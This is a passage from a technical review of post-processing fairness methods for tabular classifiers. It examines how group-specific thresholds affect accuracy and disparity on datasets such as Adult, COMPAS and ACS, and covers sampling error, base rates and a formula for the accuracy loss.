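Their count of "interventions" covers changes from an intermediate set of group-specific thresholds, not changes from the base model's predictions. They report that the method for four constraints changed about 3% of predictions on ACSIncome, yet accuracy fell by 10 points. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of predictions changed, so the 3% can't be measured from the base model's predictions.

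### A base model designed for later adjustment

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) combine fair training with post-processing. They train a neural network once, in a way meant to make later threshold changes more efficient. A user can then choose a new limit on the demographic parity difference without retraining.

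Suppose exact parity requires a threshold of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Relaxing parity moves both thresholds back toward 0.5. Restoring the original prediction for someone in group A with a score of 0.59 gains 0.18 correct predictions on average, compared with 0.02 for someone with a score of 0.51. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore push scores between 0.5 and each group's exact-parity threshold toward that threshold, so that a small relaxation recovers more accuracy. This reasoning doesn't guarantee high accuracy at exact parity itself, so the method has to be tested.

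The figures are hypervolumes, averaged over five runs. A hypervolume measures a method's whole trade-off curve as an area that grows as accuracy rises and disparity falls.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then thresholds | 0.785 | 0.760 |
| Sakata and Fukuchi's training, then thresholds | 0.801 | 0.816 |
| EPO (in-processing) | 0.724 | 0.819 |
| FairBiNN (in-processing) | 0.755 | 0.841 |
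| YOTO (in-processing, adjustable after training) | 0.649 | 0.644 |

On Adult, thresholds on an ordinary model beat all three in-processing methods, and the new training added little. On COMPAS, EPO and FairBiNN did better than ordinary thresholds. This does not clearly contradict Cruz and Hardt's finding, because the measure is demographic parity, the standard deviations on COMPAS are as high as 0.13, and the methods produce different underlying models. Unprocessing those models would show how much of the difference comes from better scores. On a second measure, which penalizes poor points along the curve, both threshold methods did better than all three in-processing methods on both datasets.

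### Fairness learned during pretraining

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many different tables. They take labeled records as input and predict the labels of new records without further training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) builds fairness into the pretraining. For each synthetic table, the procedure picks one column as the sensitive attribute and trains the network to hide information about that column while still predicting the label. The resulting model, FairTFM, is available with different strengths of this fairness penalty.

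They tested it on 120 tasks, which combine the five ACS prediction problems with eight states and three sensitive attributes.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 (foundation model without a fairness penalty) | 77.0% | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 74.4% | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| FairTFM, weak penalty | 72.9% | 0.077 | 0.098 |
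| FairTFM, strong penalty | 68.8% | 0.059 | 0.072 |

In Kenfack and colleagues' results, accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.6 per cent, or 4.1 to 8.2 percentage points, relative to TabPFNv2.5. They summarize the loss as 2 to 11 per cent relative to the strongest foundation model, but the 2 per cent figure comes from the comparison with XGBoost.

Some of that loss comes from FairTFM's network, which is much simpler than TabPFNv2.5's, rather than from fairness. When Kenfack and colleagues trained the same simple network without the fairness penalty, it was nearly as accurate as the weak-penalty version on ten tasks. The weak penalty therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, and most of the weak-penalty version's 4.1-point deficit probably comes from the simpler network. Moving from the weak penalty to the strong one lowered accuracy by another 4.1 points, and the penalty did cause this loss.

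The study compares FairTFM with exponentiated gradient but not with group-specific thresholds on TabPFNv2.5's scores. Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that such thresholds would compete well with FairTFM, since TabPFNv2.5 is the more accurate model. FairTFM has a practical advantage over them because it needs the sensitive attribute only for the labeled examples, so a bank could use it without knowing each new applicant's group.

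## How much of a reported accuracy change is caused by the fairness constraint?

Studies usually subtract the base model's accuracy from the accuracy after post-processing and treat the difference as the cost of fairness. But that difference has three parts:

reported accuracy change = change of objective + effect of the constraint + noise

The objective changes when the base model and the post-processing software optimize different metrics, such as accuracy and balanced accuracy. The effect of the constraint is the accuracy lost or gained because the groups' rates have to match. Noise comes from which records are in the training and test sets, and from any random decisions.

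To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the objective, a researcher can run the same software again with the constraint switched off. Suppose the base model is 84% accurate, and the software reaches 78% without the constraint and 77% with it. Comparing only the base model with the constrained result gives a loss of 7 percentage points, but the constraint caused only 1 of them.

### One method on eight evaluations

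In September 2026, Narla tested one post-processing method, ThresholdOptimizer from the Fairlearn toolkit, on unusually varied data. ThresholdOptimizer sets a separate threshold for each group and, where necessary, chooses at random between two thresholds. The base models were logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, all with default settings. The eight evaluations used seven data sources: COMPAS, ACS income data, Law School (used twice), MEPS, Lending Club consumer loans, US government-backed agricultural loans, and the mathematics results of 395 students. Three evaluations left out random forests, so there were 21 pairs of model and evaluation.

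The table gives the accuracy change under demographic parity for the five evaluations that recorded accuracy. The shares in the third column come from the dataset counts given earlier. The Law School and ACS shares are approximate because Narla used slightly different versions of those files.

| Evaluation | Accuracy of the best base model | Share with the more common label | Accuracy change (points) |
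|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, race | 91.3% | 89% | Logistic regression −14.8, gradient boosting −15.9, random forest −1.0 |
| MEPS, race | 85.9% | 82.8% | −7.1 to −13.3 |
| Student results, sex | 65.8% | – | Gradient boosting −7.6, random forest −7.6 |
| COMPAS, race | 68.6% | 54.5% | −3.5 at worst, with a slight gain for gradient boosting |
| ACS income, race | 75.6% | 63% | −3.5 at worst |

The effect on disparity depended on how large the disparity was at the start. The demographic parity difference fell in 9 of the 14 pairs where it began above 0.2, and rose in 3 of the 4 pairs where it began below 0.05. In the other three pairs, all on MEPS, it began between 0.069 and 0.092, and it fell in two. Counting the Law School data only once changes the 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which of its two evaluations is kept. When Narla required equalized odds instead, the equalized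 odds difference fell in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Narla concludes that the constraint tends to help where disparity is large and harm where there is little to correct. Narla also reports a 15-point loss of accuracy, several times larger than any loss Cruz and Hardt found for a single criterion.

### How much comes from the change of objective

Narla's base models used the standard threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy. Narla acknowledges that the reported losses combine the effect of this difference in thresholds with the effect of the fairness constraint, and that separating the two would require testing an unconstrained model with thresholds chosen to maximize balanced accuracy, which the study did not do.

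Another September 2026 study, *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues), indicates how much the objective alone can matter. It mainly examines removing demographic information from a model's internal representations. But it also measures ordinary models, with no fairness constraint, at a threshold of 0.5 and at the threshold that maximized balanced accuracy on validation data.

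| Dataset | Balanced threshold | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at balanced threshold | Demographic parity difference at 0.5 | Demographic parity difference at balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.22 | 84% | 78% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.18 | 85% | 76% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS | 0.39 | 68% | 64% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Dutch census | 0.43 | 83% | 82% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
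| Communities and Crime | 0.45 | 75% | 77% | 0.39 | 0.43 |

On Adult, moving the threshold lowered accuracy by 6 points, even with no attempt at fairness. The loss was largest where positive labels are rare. The gain on Communities and Crime is weak evidence because its test set has only 400 records. The figures are averages of three runs on data from which Parikh and colleagues had removed half the positive examples in the group with the lower base rate, so the effect on the original data will differ somewhat. Still, most of the 7.3 points that reject option classification lost on Adult in Li and colleagues' tests probably came from the same change of objective.

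We can bound how much of the accuracy loss in Narla's results the constraint caused. Giving everyone the same prediction satisfies demographic parity exactly, so a method that maximizes accuracy under the constraint would do at least as well as predicting the more common label for everyone. The constraint alone therefore can't reduce accuracy by more than the gap between the base model's accuracy and the share of people with that label. For logistic regression on Law School, that gap is about 2 points, but the reported loss is 14.8 points, which leaves the constrained model about 76.5% accurate, far worse than predicting that every student will pass. At least 12 points of the loss must have another cause, and the change of objective is the obvious candidate.

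On MEPS, the limit is about 3 points, so something other than the constraint accounts for at least 4 points of every reported loss and about 10 points of the largest. The limits for COMPAS and the ACS data are above 12 points, too high to rule out much. But the labels in those datasets are more evenly split, so the change of objective should reduce accuracy less, and the reported losses are smaller.

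The Law School random forest lost only 1 percentage point of accuracy while its demographic parity difference fell from 0.336 to 0.012. Narla presents this as a counterexample to the idea that a large fairness gain requires sacrificing accuracy. However, the post-processed model may simply predict a pass for nearly everyone. Predicting a pass for everyone would remove the disparity and be about as accurate as the post-processed model, whose accuracy was at most 90.3%.

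The agricultural loans have no recorded accuracy, but accuracy must have fallen there too, by roughly 4 points or more. About 5% of the loans default. The gradient boosting model originally predicted default for about 2% of them, so it was wrong about at most 7%. After post-processing, it predicted default for at least 16% of every type of business, so it wrongly predicted default for at least 11% of the loans. For Lending Club, the share of borrowers whom gradient boosting predicted would default rose from under 4% to about 40%, twice the actual default rate.

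The objective also distorts the comparison of disparities. On Adult, the demographic parity difference rose from 0.24 to 0.40 when Parikh and colleagues changed only the threshold. A constraint that lowered it to 0.30 would have removed a quarter of the disparity at the new threshold, but a study that compared the result with the base model would report an increase from 0.24.

This weakens the finding that the constraint does harm where disparity is already small. That finding rests on three increases in disparity, one of which is only from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two are on the agricultural loans, where the larger increase was from 0.009 to 0.031 for gradient boosting. A model that flags 2% of borrowers has much less room for a gap between groups than one that flags 16% to 19%. In relative terms the groups became more alike, with partnerships flagged 0.65 times as often as corporations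 originally and 1.04 times as often afterwards. An organization that ran the software with these settings would still end up with the wider gap, but it could not attribute the widening to the constraint without testing the same settings unconstrained.

Maximizing balanced accuracy can be reasonable, for example when a lender cares more about catching defaults than about the total number of errors. The lender should then compare balanced accuracy before and after applying the fairness constraint, starting from a base model whose threshold was already chosen for balanced accuracy. Cruz and Hardt avoid the problem by choosing thresholds for accuracy both with and without the constraint.

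### Tiny groups and thresholds that don't transfer

Five of the 14 pairs with high starting disparity got worse in Narla's main results, but four of those five failures depend on very few people. Two tiny racial groups can determine the largest gap on COMPAS. Narla's ACS test set has the same problem, with five Alaska Native respondents and 25 in a combined American Indian and Alaska Native category. Narla therefore recalculated the disparities using only groups with at least 30 test records.

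| Demographic parity difference, before → after | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all groups | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| COMPAS, groups of 30 or more | 0.385 → 0.187 | 0.202 → 0.163 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| ACS income, all groups | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| ACS income, groups of 30 or more | 0.301 → 0.114 | 0.276 → 0.177 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

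All six models improved on this measure, which raises the count from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14. The excluded groups hold 8 of 1,235 people in COMPAS and 30 of 20,000 in the ACS data, so they can change overall accuracy by at most 0.65 and 0.15 percentage points, respectively. They can still reverse a conclusion about disparity. Excluding them makes the measurement more stable, but the measurement then doesn't show how the method treats the people in those groups.

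The remaining failure is the random forest for student results, whose demographic parity difference rose from 0.235 to 0.363. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records used to train the base model, as Fairlearn's examples do. A random forest can nearly memorize its training data, and training accuracy was 100% on the student data and 99.6% on MEPS. The training records get scores close to their labels, while new people's scores lie more in the middle, so thresholds that equalize the groups on the training records may not equalize them on new people.

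As a check, Narla set aside a quarter of the training data and chose the thresholds on that quarter.

| Random forest | Demographic parity difference with training-data thresholds | Demographic parity difference with held-out thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Student results | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.235 → 0.007 |
| MEPS | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.086 → 0.037 |

Both increases became decreases. For logistic regression and gradient boosting on the same two datasets, thresholds chosen on held-out records gave smaller improvements than before. Those models memorize less, so there was less room for improvement, and holding out records leaves less data for training the model and choosing thresholds.

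The figure of 0.007 for student results is imprecise because the test set is small. It has 79 students, a fifth of the 395, and if about half are women, the standard error of the gap between the sexes is roughly 0.11. The test therefore can't distinguish a true gap of zero from one of 0.10. The result supports the conclusion that choosing thresholds on the training data was a problem for the random forest, but not that choosing them on held-out data solved it completely.

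The Law School data was evaluated twice, once with race as a model input and once without it, which provides an unplanned check on the effect of data preparation. For gradient boosting, the demographic parity difference fell from 0.351 to 0.030 with race included and from 0.342 to 0.014 with it removed. Both versions show a large reduction, but their final values differ by 0.016, so it would be unwise to rank two methods on a difference of 0.01 or 0.02.

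### How large is the sampling error?

Suppose a method changes 5% of predictions. Each test record then contributes 1, 0 or −1 to the net number of corrections. With *c* again as the share of predictions changed, *d* as the accuracy change and *n* as the number of test records:

standard error of the accuracy change = √((*c* − *d*²) / *n*)

When the accuracy change *d* is small, *d*² is negligible, so the standard error is close to √(*c* / *n*). If *c* is fixed at 0.05, the standard error depends only on the test set size, *n*.

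| Test records | Comparable test set | Standard error (points) | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | German Credit | 1.29 | ±2.5 |
| 1,235 | COMPAS | 0.64 | ±1.2 |
| 13,600 | Adult | 0.19 | ±0.4 |
| 320,000 | ACSIncome | 0.04 | ±0.08 |

A 1-point loss in accuracy is much stronger evidence of a real effect on a large test set than on a small one. Suppose post-processing changes 5% of a classifier's predictions. With 300 test records, that is 15 predictions. If 6 are newly right and 9 newly wrong, accuracy falls by 1 point, but 15 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 61% of the time. With 320,000 records, the same proportions are 6,400 newly right and 9,600 newly wrong. Accuracy again falls by 1 point, but the fall is now 25 times the standard error.

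A study would need about 7,700 test records to measure an accuracy loss of half a percentage point with a margin of error no larger than the loss. The German Credit dataset has 1,000 records in total. Averaging over many random splits helps only to a limited extent, because every split reuses the same 1,000 people.

The slight gain Narla reports for gradient boosting on COMPAS is probably noise, since even if only 5% of predictions changed, a gain of up to 1.2 points would be within the margin of error. Narla's 7.6-point losses on student results are each a net loss of six correct predictions out of 79. If the method changed a fifth of the predictions, the standard error would be 5 points.

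Simson and colleagues measured how much fairness methods changed F1, balanced accuracy and two disparity measures across many datasets, relative to ordinary logistic regression. A large share of the changes were 0.01 or less. On a dataset the size of German Credit, an accuracy change that small would be indistinguishable from no change.

The formula accounts only for noise from the choice of test records. Random decisions add more noise. Narla found that identical runs of ThresholdOptimizer gave different results until the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, was fixed. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but a different seed would still give a different result. The training data are another source of variation, which several studies have tried to measure by repeating their experiments.

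### Repeated splits, from 2018 to 2026

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) tested four fairness methods on Adult, German Credit, two versions of COMPAS, and Ricci, a dataset of 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam. They ran each method on ten random splits, training on two thirds of the data and testing on the rest.

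No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and results for the same method varied widely between train-test splits. On Adult, one in-processing method seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and fairness between the sexes, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much that Friedler and colleagues hesitated to recommend it. On Ricci, a test set has about 39 people, so changing one prediction can change accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

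None of the four methods was post-processing, so the study supports a general warning about splits but no conclusion about group-specific thresholds. Friedler and colleagues advised researchers to report results over several random splits and to prepare the data the same way for every method they compare.

In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) extended the test to post-processing and increased the number of splits to 100. They ran nine experiments with random forests, on datasets including Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and MEPS. Two of the three fairness methods they tested were post-processing methods: the version of equalized odds that uses only the base model's decisions, and a more general method of their own, which they advise against using in practice.

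Accuracy usually fell, sometimes severely. It rose on some splits, but not consistently enough to be a reliable gain. Disparity on new data could improve or get worse, and in four of the nine experiments no method reached the fairness target. The fairness measure usually had about ten times as much uncertainty as accuracy.

The choice of fairness metric explains part of this failure more simply than noise does. Six of the nine experiments judged fairness by precision or by the share of negative predictions that are wrong, and equalized odds post-processing doesn't try to equalize either one. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point about a follow-up experiment on Adult, where equalized odds post-processing worsened the gap in precision. Their use of random forests may also matter. If a forest fits its training data almost perfectly, those data have almost no error-rate gap left to correct,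 which might be why equalized odds post-processing did almost nothing on COMPAS.

They also derived a formula for how much a combined measure of loss and unfairness varies between samples. The part of the variance that comes from the fairness term is inversely proportional to each group's share of the data. Halving a group's share doubles that part of the variance, which raises that part's standard deviation by about 41%. In simulations with 20,000 records, the fairness measure became less stable as one group became rarer. This helps explain why the smallest groups had so much influence on Narla's results.

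Agrawal and colleagues then tried weaker corrections. For post-processing, they multiplied the probability of changing each prediction by a number between 0 and 1. A partial correction gave fairer results on new data than the full one in 12 of 27 combinations of experiment and method. Because they tried several strengths, a partial correction could beat the full one by luck. Still, the results show that full correction on the training data is not always the best way to reduce disparity on new data.

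*FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods, standardizes data preparation and the proportions of training and test data, because small variations in either can change the results. This removes avoidable differences between studies, but not sampling error. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) argues that random test sets can give inaccurate measurements of fairness, and selects test records by propensity score matching, which pairs members of different groups who have similar features. Matching helps compare similar people, but a lender also needs to know how a model performs on its actual mix of applicants.

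Repeated splits are now common, but formal tests are less common. *FairSplit* (2026) reports means and standard deviations over five runs with different splits and random starting points, but no significance tests. Standard deviations are hard to use for comparing methods, because the results of two methods tested on the same five splits tend to rise and fall together. The average difference between the two methods, with its own standard error, would be more informative.

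### How much depends on the training run

Cooper and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, a preprint from 2023, looked at individual predictions instead of averages. They drew 101 random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each, and compared the models' predictions for the same test records. For each person they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree:

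self-consistency = 1 − 2 × (positive predictions × negative predictions) / (101 × 100)

If all 101 models agree, the result is 1. If 83 predict one label and 18 the other, it is 0.70, and an even split gives about 0.5. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of test records scored below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which sample the model was trained on. On Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions for men were less consistent than those for women.

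Random variation between training runs matters more when a fairness method requires retraining. An in-processing study compares two separately trained models, so the accuracy change includes random differences between them. Most of that variation cancels out in a post-processing study, which compares the same model before and after adjustment, though the size of the original disparity still depends on the training run.

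Cooper and colleagues go much further and argue that fairness methods are often unnecessary on these benchmarks. They combined many models and made no prediction for people on whom the models disagreed too much. Almost all the benchmark tasks then had nearly equal error rates between groups without any fairness method, though Adult was one of two exceptions. On COMPAS with logistic regression, the average gap in false positive rates was only 2.1 points even before they combined the models.

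These findings have two limits. First, declining to predict removes difficult cases. On Adult, the combined model that abstained most had an error rate of 8% for people who got a prediction, but it would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the others, who still need a decision. Second, variation between training runs doesn't explain the large racial disparities that other studies find on COMPAS. Li and colleagues measured an average odds difference of 0.257, which is far too large to be noise, since the standard error of a gap in error rates is roughly 0.04 with about 1,200 test records. The studies probably differ in how they prepared the data or grouped people by race, since Cooper and colleagues compared white defendants with everyone else.

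Two studies from September 2026 repeated their training runs and reached opposite results. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested post-processing on about 42,000 records from a vendor-controlled early-warning system. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, the method changed 706 predictions every time when the groups were domestic and international residents, none when they were women and men, and 86 or 87 when they were age groups. But only a logistic regression could vary between runs, and it was trained on the same records each time. Logistic regression has essentially one best solution, so every seed should find it. Drawing new training samples, as Cooper and colleagues did, would have been a harder test.

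*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found much more variation in speech models. For one comparison between ethnic groups, two models trained once each had to differ by more than 0.30 on its disparity measure before the difference exceeded the variation between seeds. This estimate comes from only six runs, and speech models are very different from tabular classifiers. But the underlying rule applies more widely. The difference between two single, independent runs should exceed 2.77 times the standard deviation of one run. On Adult, where accuracy varies between random splits with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, two results from different splits would have to differ by more than 0.8 points. Comparing accuracy before and after post-processing on the same test records lowers this threshold to about 0.4 points when 5% of predictions change.

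## Why does the effect differ between datasets and sensitive attributes?

In Narla's evaluations, the same software lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point in one test and by 15 in another. Sampling noise and differences in objective explain some of that range. The rest depends mostly on the size of the disparity, the size of the groups, and how many people score near the threshold.

### Base rates and the least possible error

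When base rates differ, demographic parity forces any classifier to make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. The proof takes three steps:

1. If 31% of a group have a positive label but only 20% get a positive prediction, at least 11% of the group must have a wrong prediction. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its share of positive predictions.
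2. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same share of positive predictions. Call it *r*.
3. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the distance from one base rate to *r* plus the distance from *r* to the other. That sum cannot be smaller than the distance between the two base rates.

In Adult, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have the positive label, so if both groups get positive predictions at the same rate, their error rates must add up to at least 19.7%. For example, if 20% of each group get a positive prediction, at least 11.0% of men and 8.7% of women get a wrong one. When some disparity remains, the minimum falls by the same amount, so with a demographic parity difference of 0.05 it would be 14.7%.

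The bound weights both groups equally, but overall accuracy weights them by size. Men make up 67.3% of Adult. A perfect classifier reaches parity with the least loss of accuracy if the men's predictions stay the same and another 19.7% of women get positive predictions, all of them wrong. This lowers overall accuracy by 0.327 × 19.7, or 6.4 percentage points. Lowering the share of men with positive predictions to 11.3% instead would reduce accuracy by 13.3 points.

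A real model can lose much less than 6.4 points, because the bound sets a minimum for total errors, not for additional ones. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on Adult with no fairness constraint. Its error rates were about 19.5% for men and 8.0% for women, which already add up to 27.5%. Its accuracy was 84.3%, well below the 93.6% that demographic parity would still allow. Post-processing an imperfect classifier can change predictions that were little better than guesses, which loses little accuracy. A perfect classifier has no such borderline cases, so every change adds an error.

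Zhao and Gordon also used an in-processing method, training versions of the network that hide information about sex. One version reduced the demographic parity difference from 0.189 to 0.032 and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. A stronger setting lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but reduced the difference only to 0.028.

Equalized odds, by contrast, costs a perfect classifier nothing. For imperfect classifiers, the loss depends on how well the scores separate positive from negative labels in each group. Base rates still matter, though. Suppose two equally large groups have the same ROC curve, with these three thresholds available:

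| False positive rate | True positive rate | Accuracy if 60% have a positive label | Accuracy if 30% have a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 66% | 78% |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 74% | 77% |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 75% | 67.5% |

Without a constraint, accuracy is highest at the last point for the group with more positive labels and at the first point for the other group, averaging 76.5%. Equalized odds requires both groups to use the same point, and the best choice is the middle one, which gives 75.5%. Accuracy therefore falls by 1 percentage point even though the model predicts both groups equally well.

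### A formula for the loss

The bound does not predict how much accuracy an ordinary model will lose, but a simple approximation does. Suppose the scores are accurate, the base model's threshold is 0.5, and people are spread evenly over the scores near it. Let *f* be the density of people there, so that *f* = 1 means each 0.01-wide interval of scores contains 1% of each group. If the groups make up shares *a* and *b* of the population and the demographic parity difference is *G*, then closing the gap with the best thresholds gives:

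accuracy loss ≈ *a* × *b* × *G*² / *f*

Moving one group's threshold by *x* changes the predictions for a share *f* × *x* of the group. Each change loses *x* correct predictions on average, so the group loses *f* × *x*². The two thresholds must move by a total of *G* / *f*, and the total loss is smallest when each moves in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Adding up the losses gives the formula.

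The table applies it to one dataset with three sensitive attributes. In each case the larger group is favored, the initial disparity is 0.20 and *f* is 1.

| Larger and smaller group | Thresholds | Predictions changed | Overall accuracy loss (points) | Loss within the smaller group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.60 and 0.40 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.54 and 0.34 | 6.4% | 0.64 | 2.6 |
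| 95% and 5% | 0.51 and 0.31 | 1.9% | 0.19 | 3.6 |

With the same records, model and disparity, enforcing parity among 10,000 people adds 100 errors when the groups are equally large but only 19 when one group makes up 5%. A small overall loss can therefore result simply from one group being small.

Some benchmark groups are so small that they barely affect accuracy. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) lists the smallest group in each of its training sets. In Adult, the smallest racial group has 246 of 29,304 people. In COMPAS, it has 6 of 4,328, and 5 of those 6 have a positive label, compared with 45% of everyone else. Six people are too few to estimate a useful threshold, but even a bad threshold for them would change at most 0.14% of predictions.

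**The size of the disparity** matters more than anything else in the formula because it is squared. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) measured the disparity for several base models before any correction, averaging over 20 random splits.

| Dataset and attribute | Logistic regression | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.185 |
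| Adult, race | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.087 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.265 | 0.170 | 0.279 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.182 | 0.150 | 0.226 |
| German Credit, age | 0.202 | 0.128 | 0.154 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 0.201 | 0.196 | 0.123 |
| MEPS, race | 0.113 | 0.094 | 0.087 |

On Adult, the disparity is about half as large for race as for sex. That difference alone would make the loss for race between a fifth and a third of the loss for sex, which fits the smaller losses for race in Li and colleagues' tests. The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of attribute. For sex on COMPAS, the disparity is 0.170 with a random forest and 0.265 with logistic regression. If both models' scores are equally dense near the threshold, the formula predicts a loss 2.4 times as large for logistic regression.

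The loss is smaller when **more people are near the threshold**, because a method can then close the gap without changing confident predictions. Halving *f* doubles the loss. In the first row of the group-size table, for example, halving *f* would mean that the thresholds had to move to 0.70 and 0.30, and accuracy would fall by 2 points.

Corrections can lose little accuracy on tasks that are hard to predict, partly because the scores are closer to the threshold. If scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.5, accuracy equals 0.5 plus the average distance of the scores from 0.5. That distance is 0.15 for a model with 65% accuracy, which is typical for COMPAS, and 0.35 for a model with 85% accuracy on Adult. In Li and colleagues' tests, reject option classification lost less than 1 point of accuracy on COMPAS, although the even split between labels there also helped.

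**Class imbalance** limits the accuracy loss in two ways. First, when few people get a positive prediction, the gap between groups cannot be large. If 5% of the favored group get one, the demographic parity difference is at most 0.05. Second, the constraint alone cannot reduce accuracy by more than the model's lead over predicting the more common label for everyone. This limit, used above for Narla's results, applies to equalized odds as well as demographic parity. In Ding and colleagues' results for gradient boosting on the ACS tasks, the model that predicts who has kept the same address is 75.7% accurate and the constant prediction is 73.6% accurate, so fairness can reduce accuracy by at most 2.1 points. On the employment task, the figures are 78.5% and 56.7%, so the limit is 21.8 points.

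Ding and colleagues tested the effect of class balance by rebuilding Adult from census records with exact incomes and varying the cut-off for high income between about $6,000 and $70,000. Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity lowered accuracy much more when the cut-off was near $25,000, close to the median income of $26,000, than when it was near the usual $50,000. Results on the standard Adult dataset may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost when the label is more evenly divided. At the highest cut-offs, so few people had a positive label that the estimates of equal opportunity were too imprecise to compare methods.

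**How well other features predict the group.** If a model does not use the sensitive attribute, it can treat groups differently only through features that are related to it. This puts a limit on the disparity:

demographic parity difference ≤ 2 × AUC − 1

Here AUC measures how well the best possible model could predict a person's group from the same features. It limits the gap in positive prediction rates between groups because the classifier's decisions could themselves be used to guess group membership. A gap of 0.30 would give those guesses an AUC of 0.65. If the features contain no information about the group, AUC is 0.5 and the gap is zero, even when base rates differ. With group-specific thresholds, predictability therefore matters mainly because it affects the size of the initial disparity. It matters more directly for methods that must infer the group.

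**The number of groups.** With more than two groups, the formula for demographic parity becomes:

accuracy loss ≈ variance between groups in the share of positive predictions / *f*

Each group affects accuracy in proportion to its size, so adding a small group makes little difference. If 1% of people belong to a group whose share of positive predictions is 0.30 below everyone else's, raising that share to match lowers accuracy by about 0.09 points when *f* is 1. The journal version of *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2022) extends the paper's lower bound to more than two groups and computes it with a linear program.

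Under exact equalized odds, by contrast, one small group can limit accuracy for all the others. Suppose the model's scores carry no information about the labels for a group that makes up 1% of people. That group can only reach points on the diagonal of the ROC plot, where predictions are unrelated to labels, and equalized odds requires every other group to be at the same point. The constraint can then remove all the accuracy the model had gained over a constant prediction. This helps explain why Cruz and Hardt found equalized odds harder to satisfy with four racial groups than with two, and why relaxing the constraint slightly helps so much.

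### What 44 datasets add

Most studies use too few datasets to test which of these factors matter in practice. In October 2025, Simson and colleagues released FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets, the smallest with 118 records and the largest with 3.2 million. Combining each dataset with its sensitive attributes gave 136 scenarios. For each scenario, they trained an ordinary logistic regression and seven fairness methods on five random splits, 5,440 models in total.

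The study measured performance by balanced accuracy and F1, so it doesn't estimate the change in accuracy. It also reduced every sensitive attribute to two groups, the majority and everyone else, which hides differences among minority groups.

Simson and colleagues describe the many changes of 0.01 or less as cases where the fairness methods were ineffective. That description fits a tiny change in disparity, but a tiny change in balanced accuracy is a good result if disparity fell. Some scenarios may also have had little disparity to remove. Among the larger changes, disparity and performance often fell together.

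No method was best in every case. Simson and colleagues selected 22 scenarios, each from a different dataset, by repeatedly adding the one whose results had the lowest average correlation with those already chosen. This average correlation was negative at every step. A method's success on one of these datasets is a poor guide to its success on the others, though the selection was designed to find such contrasts.

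FairGround's post-processing results are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which method it tested. The text describes group-specific thresholds and cites Hardt and colleagues, but a table calls the method calibrated equalized odds. If the table is right, FairGround provides no evidence about group-specific thresholds.

That table records whether each method ever had the lowest disparity. Across the full collection, the post-processing method came first at least once on both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but it never did on the three most popular datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Coming first once in 136 scenarios is a low bar, but a researcher who used only those three datasets would not have seen the method meet it.

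Simson and colleagues trained random forests to predict each method's effect from dataset traits such as the number of records, group sizes and base rates, then measured how much the predictions depended on each trait. For changes in the equal opportunity difference, the most important trait on average was how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute, and it mattered for all seven methods. The gap in base rates was very important for some methods and negligible for others.

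These importance scores do not show whether a trait makes the effect larger or smaller, or whether it causes the effect. They can also divide importance arbitrarily between related traits, such as a large base-rate gap and a large initial disparity, which often occur together. Still, the finding fits the limit above, since there is less disparity to remove when a dataset's features reveal little about the group.

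### The same income task in different states

Datasets differ in many ways at once, including their labels and features. Ding and colleagues kept both the same and varied only the population by training a gradient boosting model on ACSIncome in each US state. They then used group-specific thresholds to reach demographic parity between racial groups. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by nearly 5 in others.

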